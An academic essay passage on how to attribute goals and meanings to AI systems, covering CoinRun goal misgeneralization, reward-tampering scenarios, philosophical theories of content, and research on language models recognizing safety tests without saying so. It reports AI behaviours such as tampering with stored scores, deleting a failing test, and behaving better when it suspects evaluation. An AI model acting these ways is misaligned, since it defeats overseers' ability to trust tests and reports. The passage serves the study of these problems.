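Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the best-known experiment on goals that training fails to distinguish, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A neural network played the game, seeing only the pixels on the screen. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied widely, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

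The team then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 new levels, and their agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. This doesn't show that the agent was at least partly looking for coins, because a simple program that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50% of levels just because it was on the way. The trained agent's small advantage plausibly came from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in plain view behind it.

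Slightly more varied training makes a large difference. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in just 2% of the training levels made the agent pursue it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the last fifth of each level learned to find them anywhere.

Besides "get the coin" and "go right", a third possible goal was to reach the tall wall at the end, but further experiments by Langosco and colleagues counted against this. They also found that the agent's *actor*, which chooses the moves, had learned a direction, while its *critic*, which estimates how much reward is coming, had learned a location. The agent as a whole may therefore not have had a single goal.

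### What the goal was before the test

On the training levels, "get the coin", "reach the end" and "go right" all predict the same moves. If only actual behavior in training can fix a goal, no fact settled which of these goals the agent had. On Lewis's view, what an agent would do in other circumstances also counts. The test didn't change the network's weights, so the agent would already have ignored a misplaced coin on the day training ended.

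We could still attribute the original goal to the agent by attributing different beliefs to it. Perhaps it wanted the coin and believed that coins are always at the end, or couldn't recognize one anywhere else. Rationality charity counts against attributing a belief that conflicts with what is on the screen, but only if the network can use that part of the screen. Researchers could check this with a probe for the coin's position. If the network registered that the coin was behind the agent, and the actor went right whatever the probe showed, it would be hard to maintain that the agent had merely lost track of the coin.

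A causal account can't apply to goals directly, because an agent has a goal before the outcome exists, and often the outcome never happens. A causal theorist would have to say that goals get their content from other states, such as a state that tracks coins. On this view, if no such state guided the agent's movements, the agent never had a goal about coins, even while it collected a coin on every level.

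Teleosemantics can support the opposite conclusion. Training strengthened the habit of moving right because it led to coins. On an account like Millikan's, the habit could therefore have the proper function of getting coins, in which case the agent in the test was malfunctioning. But Langosco and colleagues compare their agents with human beings, who care more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Natural selection favored hunger because well-fed people left more descendants, yet it would be strange to say that hunger is a desire for descendants. A teleosemanticist can reply that the immediate function of hunger is to get food. But then the immediate function of what the CoinRun network learned could be to move right, and the training history would no longer favor the coin as the network's goal.

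A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues makes it harder to say that testing an agent in a new situation only reveals a goal it already had. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. If the states that steered it in training responded to yellow but not to shape, it had already been seeking yellow things. But perhaps both color and shape had steered it, and color happened to have the stronger effect when the agent first had to choose between them. In that case it is more natural to say that the original goal was indeterminate and that the agent extended it to a new situation. The agent's behavior in the test would be the same either way, so we would have to look at the mechanism to tell which happened.

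In a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Rohin Shah asks why attributing a goal to a system should predict its behavior in circumstances unlike any we have seen, if we attribute the goal because it predicts what the system has done so far. Shah thinks the prediction needs more support, such as details of the mechanism or of what the training method tends to produce. In reply, jbkjr agrees and says that an interpretation will generalize well only if it mirrors the processes that cause the behavior.

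### The task, the rater or the reward

The distance problem also arises for goals. Suppose a language model writes a report, a rater reads and approves it, a computer stores a high score, and training adjusts the weights based on that score. After thousands of such rounds, the model could come to aim at writing good reports, getting the rater's approval, or getting high scores.

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne described a simple case of this ambiguity. A box displays a number that measures how well things are going in the world. A camera reads the number, and whatever it reads becomes an agent's reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the number on the box and that it depends on what the camera sees. The agent could test them by holding a card with a high number in front of the camera. Cohen and his colleagues argue that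 a sufficiently advanced agent would have reason to try this and, once it had learned the answer, to take control of its reward.

Their argument concerns an agent that plans to get as much reward as it can, but training by reward doesn't have to produce such an agent. The CoinRun network never received its reward as an input. The reward only changed its weights, so none of its states had to be about reward. A language model differs because its pretraining text may have described raters and reward, and it could use what it learned from that text.

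When a perceptual state could be about several links in a causal chain, the system often behaves the same way whichever it is about. Goals are easier to separate in this respect, because an agent can act on some links and not others:

| Opportunity | If it wants the task done | If it wants approval | If it wants a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a mistake that the rater won't notice | Corrects it | Has no reason to | Has no reason to |
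| Change the stored score without the rater knowing | Has no reason to | Has no reason to | Changes it |

These tests would settle what the agent wants only if we knew what it believed. An agent that leaves the score alone may want the task done, or it may want a high score and expect to be caught if it tampers. Punishing the agent whenever it tampers could strengthen either its desire to do the task or its expectation of being caught.

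Bellot and colleagues quantify a version of this problem. Suppose their medical system has learned to aim at its own measure of health instead of the one its developers observe. If we assume nothing about how the two measures are related, we can't infer from its past behavior which treatment it will prefer for the new patients. If we assume instead that whenever the developers' measure indicates health, the system's own measure does so at least 90% of the time, its preference for treatment 1 over treatment 0 can be no lower than −0.64, on a scale where −1 means we know nothing. If the two measures were identical, the lower limit would be −0.4. Neither figure rules out treatment 0, but the 90% assumption recovers some of the lost information. We would still have to justify that assumption with something other than the system's choices.

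### Evidence from language-model agents

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports that observers of agents' actions in a navigation task could identify the agents' motivations almost perfectly, but their belief systems less than half the time. The paper recommends asking agents to explain their decisions, and having them compete or negotiate, to reveal what navigating alone does not. The near-perfect score doesn't necessarily show that motives are easy to infer. An accuracy score requires a set of candidate motives and a known right answer, and observers can choose very well from such a set without being able to separate motives that would produce the same route.

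Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behavior and the internal states of GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected the grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, or swapped the start and the goal. This is good evidence that the model was not pursuing a goal like "go right", since going right would have failed on many of the altered grids.

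The team then added objects. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, which now did nothing, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. In another test, one of two equally short routes had a useless key on it. The agent picked up that key 67.3% of the time and reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key.

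The numbers fit two explanations. One is that the agent had acquired a minor goal of collecting keys. The other is that it wanted only to reach the goal square and mistakenly thought the key might help, an understandable error for a model trained on text in which keys usually open something.

Internal evidence can help with this kind of question. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the model's rough map of the grid, including its own position and the location of the goal, and found that its actions were broadly consistent with that map. If an agent walks the wrong way because its map puts the goal in the wrong place, we can explain the detour without attributing a different goal to it. But a map of the grid can't settle the question about the key, because the model could know exactly where the key is under either explanation. Researchers would need to find a state that records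 whether the key is useful, change it from "useful" to "useless", and see whether the agent then walks past the key.

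## Combined accounts and what a feature label can claim

Finding a state that records whether a key is useful would help explain the agent's detour only if we could say what that state is about. None of the accounts so far can do this for every state. Causal and functional accounts work best for states close to a system's inputs, and we can't apply charity until we know what the system's evidence is. Some philosophers have therefore combined the accounts.

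### Joining the accounts

Robert Williams's 2020 book uses both function and charity to explain what mental states are about. The function that evolution or learning gave a perception or an action determines its content. An interpreter takes these contents as given and then applies charity, looking for the beliefs and desires that most reasonably connect what a person sees with what she does. If Sally sees a tomato, the interpreter is entitled to say that she has evidence of a tomato and not of mud, because function has already settled what her perception is about.

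A language model's nearest equivalents of perception and action both consist of text. If the function of its first layers is to register tokens and the function of its last layers is to produce them, then the contents fixed at both ends are about text. The most reasonable beliefs in between might still be about bridges, but the contents at the two ends don't require them to be.

Chalmers draws almost the same division. In his theory, something like information is central for perception, and use, mainly the inferences a state takes part in, is central for thought. This version makes an unreasonable thinker easier to interpret than Williams's does. It still doesn't decide between rival contents that share a causal chain, because information favors tokens over bridges and several contents may fit the same inferences.

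Both theories also need a border between perception and thought. A transformer has no distinct sense organs, like a frog's eyes, to help mark that border. Its dozens of layers have much the same design, so a state halfway through could get its content by either the rule for perception or the rule for thought.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) adapt existing theories of content to machines. They accept that content depends partly on a system's history and surroundings, but they think the theories explaining how include details specific to humans. Kripke's account of names, for instance, requires people who name things and intend to use the names as others do. Cappelen and Dever want to remove such details without reducing the theories to the empty claim that content depends on some relation to the environment.

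Cappelen and Dever's main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary network that judges whether loan applicants are high risk. A programmer, Pat, labeled thousands of past applicants, and training rewarded the network for matching the labels. They propose that this training fixes reference as a naming ceremony does in Kripke's account, even though nobody ever pointed at high risk and named it for the network. The training rules out most permuted referents because Pat labeled borrowers, not cherries.

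Some more ordinary rival interpretations remain. Suppose Pat mistakenly marked three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The output means "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it is about whatever the applicants with that mark really had in common, and "high risk" if it is about what Pat meant to mark. If Pat invented some of the applicants, so that there is no fact about whether they would have repaid, it might mean "what Pat thinks is high risk".

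Cappelen and Dever choose among theories by adapting Timothy Williamson's proposal about maximizing knowledge. Williamson imagines Alex, who thinks faces reveal character and forms three false beliefs about the character of Bea, who is standing in front of him. A stranger in New Zealand has all three traits. Truth charity, which assigns reference so that the most beliefs come out true, implies that Alex's "she" refers to the stranger. But Alex knows only that she is in front of him, and he knows this only if "she" refers to Bea. Williamson would therefore maximize Alex's knowledge, while Cappelen and Dever would maximize the interpreter's, because we attribute contents to AI systems in order to learn from them.

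By that standard, "high risk" is presumably a better reading than the version with three names, from which a bank would learn nothing about new applicants. But a regulator who suspects Pat of prejudice might learn more by reading the output as Pat's opinion. Cappelen and Dever allow that interpreters with other interests may need other principles, so content could depend on who is interpreting. Their proposal is also hard to apply to features, since nobody labels examples of what a feature should detect while a language model is training. It applies more easily to a probe, which people train on labeled examples.

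### Living with more than one interpretation

We could instead accept that several interpretations are equally good. Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* is the best-known view that allows this. As jbkjr explains, we can predict what a housekeeping robot will do from its physical parts, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent. To treat it as an agent, we work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have and expect it to act on them. As a rule of thumb, we assume the agent believes the truths that matter to it and that its experience has made available. For example, if people in a pub are discussing AI while a football match is on television, we expect those who care only about football to leave with beliefs about the match.

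Dennett considers belief objective, because the intentional strategy predicts some systems well, but he thinks we can discern beliefs only by using it. On this view, two sets of beliefs that predict a system equally well can be equally correct.

A more pragmatic view treats an interpretation as a tool, which need only help people predict what a system will do and find what to change. In a comment on jbkjr's essay, Charlie Steiner says that the best model of an agent depends partly on what the observer hopes to get from it. Some interpretations still fail this test. Another commenter, Chris Leong, describes a metal ball that seems to be an agent because a magnet controls it. Attributing goals to the ball may predict its path well, but anyone who wanted to change the path would have to find the magnet. Interpretations with permuted referents pass the test, but a pragmatist has no reason to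 mind, because choosing between them would never change what anyone should do.

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues that indeterminacy threatens Chalmers's plan for thought logging. If interpretationism is right and several sets of attitudes fit an agent equally well, there is no single series of thoughts to record, and the log will depend on choices the interpreter has already made. This matters for safety because whether an agent is trustworthy seems to depend on what it believes and wants. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or defend stricter constraints on interpretation.

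An interpretationist can reply that whatever all the acceptable interpretations share is still a fact about the agent. This follows Lewis's suggestion that we attribute to Karl only what the tied interpretations have in common. For example, under both interpretations, the coding assistant that deleted a failing test expected the deletion to remove the failure message. A log could record that expectation without favoring either interpretation.

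The reply preserves less information than an overseer would like. The entry shared by all the interpretations leaves out whether the assistant was trying to do its job. With permuted assignments, the interpretations share the truth conditions of whole thoughts but almost nothing about what the parts of those thoughts refer to. What they share also depends on which interpretations count as acceptable, so an interpreter who chooses different constraints may get a different log.

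### A feature labeled "this is a test"

Safety testers want to know whether a model recognizes their tests, because it might behave better when it does. A model's written output is becoming a poor guide to this. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When testers asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

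Suppose researchers find a feature that is active during tests and label it "this is a test". It might mean that the model is being evaluated, that the text is contrived, or that no real person will be affected. These usually go together, but they can come apart:

| Situation | Being evaluated | Contrived text | No real person affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers stage a blackmail scenario | True | True | True |
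| A company grades the model's replies to live customers | True | False | False |
| A customer pastes a real request into a stiff template | False | True | False |
| A forgotten program resends old requests and deletes the replies | False | False | True |

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a safety report from 2025, contains some of the most detailed evidence. The features it lists have labels such as "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and "lessons or tests from fate or God", but none is labelled "this is a test". The team also made directions by subtracting the activations on one prompt from those on another, for example with one prompt describing a test and the other a conversation.

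In 100 staged scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, Sonnet 4.5 never did, and more than 80% of the time it said it was being tested. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention testing less. Suppressing some of them also led to misconduct, in at most 8–9% of scenarios. Suppressing ten random features reduced the mentions by less and never led to misconduct.

Other experiments help separate "being evaluated" from "contrived text". *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) trained a probe on Llama 3.1 8B in the usual way, with benchmark questions as tests and casual requests as ordinary use. The probe classified 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests when they were in a benchmark format. Training on examples that separated format from purpose reduced this to 7.2%. But the new probe may only have learned to recognize the datasets, since its test questions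 came from the same sources as its training questions. It classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests.

Donnelly and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it judged that it was being evaluated, without discussing this in its reasoning. On a multiple-choice benchmark, it added the sign to 99.7% of its answers. When told that this was not an evaluation, it added the sign to only 0.1%, although the questions looked the same, so format alone can't explain the sign. But none of the methods the researchers tried could reliably predict the sign from the model's activations.

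jeibros reports in *Claude knows when you're testing it* that Anthropic found internal signs of unspoken test awareness in under 1% of real conversations and in 16–26% of safety tests. The signs weakened when researchers rewrote the tests to look more like genuine requests. If the signs mean "this is a test", the rewriting made the model miss some tests, but they could instead mean "this text is contrived", in which case they may have been accurate both times.

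The interpretation that the "fake or suspicious content" feature means no real person is affected has had the least direct testing. In one simulated audit, Anthropic had Sonnet 4.5 run a mine whose waste was poisoning villages downstream. The model normally called this a test and refused to take part. With the feature suppressed, it treated the poisonings as an acceptable trade-off. If the feature meant that nobody real would be hurt, and the model cared about people, suppressing it should have made the model more careful.

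A hypothetical feature that combines these findings lets us compare the accounts. It is active on staged scenarios and on some genuine requests that look like tests, but less active on realistic tests. Suppressing it makes the model mention tests less and misbehave slightly more. A similar feature already exists after pretraining.

| Account | Verdict on the imagined feature | What would change the verdict |
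|---|---|---|
| Truth charity | Contrived text, which makes its responses to test-like requests correct | It responds to realistic tests and ignores genuine requests that look like tests |
| Rationality charity | Being evaluated, since a model that wants to look good has reason to behave when watched | Suppressing it makes the model more careful about hurting people |
| Naturalness and shared structure | No clear choice among the three | The apparent errors follow a pattern that another category explains |
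| Causal accounts | Contrived text, the nearest of the possible causes | Tests still activate it after researchers block its response to the wording |
| Teleosemantics | Contrived text, if it keeps its function from pretraining | Later training strengthened it because it picked out tests |
| Williams's layered theory | Being evaluated if it belongs to thought, contrived text if it belongs to perception | Evidence that moves it across that border |
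| Chalmers's combination | Being evaluated, if the model infers from it that someone will judge the answer | The model draws conclusions from it only about the style of the text |
| Cappelen and Dever | "Test" for the output of a probe trained on that label, unsettled for the feature itself | Another reading would let overseers learn more |
| Dennett and pragmatic views | Whichever reading best predicts the behavior of interest | Another reading predicts better in a new situation |

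Some of these verdicts are weak. Rationality charity assumes that the model wants to look good, but Anthropic notes that recognizing a test might instead remind a model of its ethical principles. Teleosemantics also supports "being evaluated" less than it seems to. In reinforcement learning every answer gets a score, so a model has little chance to learn to distinguish scored answers from unscored ones. It could more easily learn to tell staged prompts from natural ones.

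If the feature helps prevent misconduct and is common in tests but rare in ordinary use, then good behavior while it is active gives an overseer weaker evidence of good behavior elsewhere, whichever reading is right.

The reverse inference, that a model showing no internal signs of awareness is unaware, is riskier. *Evaluation Awareness* summarizes Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, which showed such signs in about 29% of audit scenarios. The summary suggests that behavior in the other 71% is a more reliable guide. But if the signs track contrived text, the model could have recognized a realistic test without showing them.

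### What each kind of evidence supports

Activation data support claims about which inputs a state distinguishes, among those that researchers tried. For example, such data would justify the label "more active on staged safety scenarios than on ordinary chats". Even this label needs care, because a trivial cue can account for most of the difference in activation. In one benchmark that Donnelly and colleagues used, the prompt's first word, "Answer" or "Make", predicted the section sign almost perfectly.

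A probe also adds an interpretation to the activations it reads. *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) treats any readout that an auditor supplies as part of the measuring instrument. Under this rule, the word "test" describes the probe's output, and only evidence from the network's own mechanisms could show that the network interprets its activations the same way.

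Interventions support claims about what a state does in a particular task. Anthropic's results justify saying that some directions help prevent misconduct in some staged scenarios. They don't justify extending this to all scenarios, since suppressing the same directions in a set of scenarios about financial crimes never led to misconduct. Interventions also don't show how much a state matters when nobody interferes with it. In an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, the natural activity of four of the features predicted misconduct only weakly.

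New environments can separate properties that previously coincided, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. They support claims that a state or behavior follows one property rather than another under the conditions tested. To test whether our feature means that no real person is affected, researchers could keep the wording and grading the same and change only what the model learns about who will receive its answer. If the feature responds, "being evaluated" and "contrived text" are both incomplete labels.

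Training records show when a state appeared. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) probed copies of two Olmo 3 models saved during training. Both models could already separate test prompts from ordinary ones after pretraining, so later training didn't create the distinction. The separation improved at the next stage of training, and the direction then stayed almost the same.

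It takes more to show why training kept a state than to show that the state helps now, and Quigley and Maynard treat these as separate questions. In trials on a simple simulated agent and a set of word vectors, they found evidence that a mechanism was contributing to success, but they couldn't establish that training had kept it for that reason. For the test feature, researchers could repeat the later training with scenarios in which recognizing a test brings no advantage, and check whether the feature still grows. According to teleosemantics, the result would bear directly on what the feature means. On an account based only on present causes or use, it would explain how the feature came about, but researchers would need other evidence to determine its meaning.
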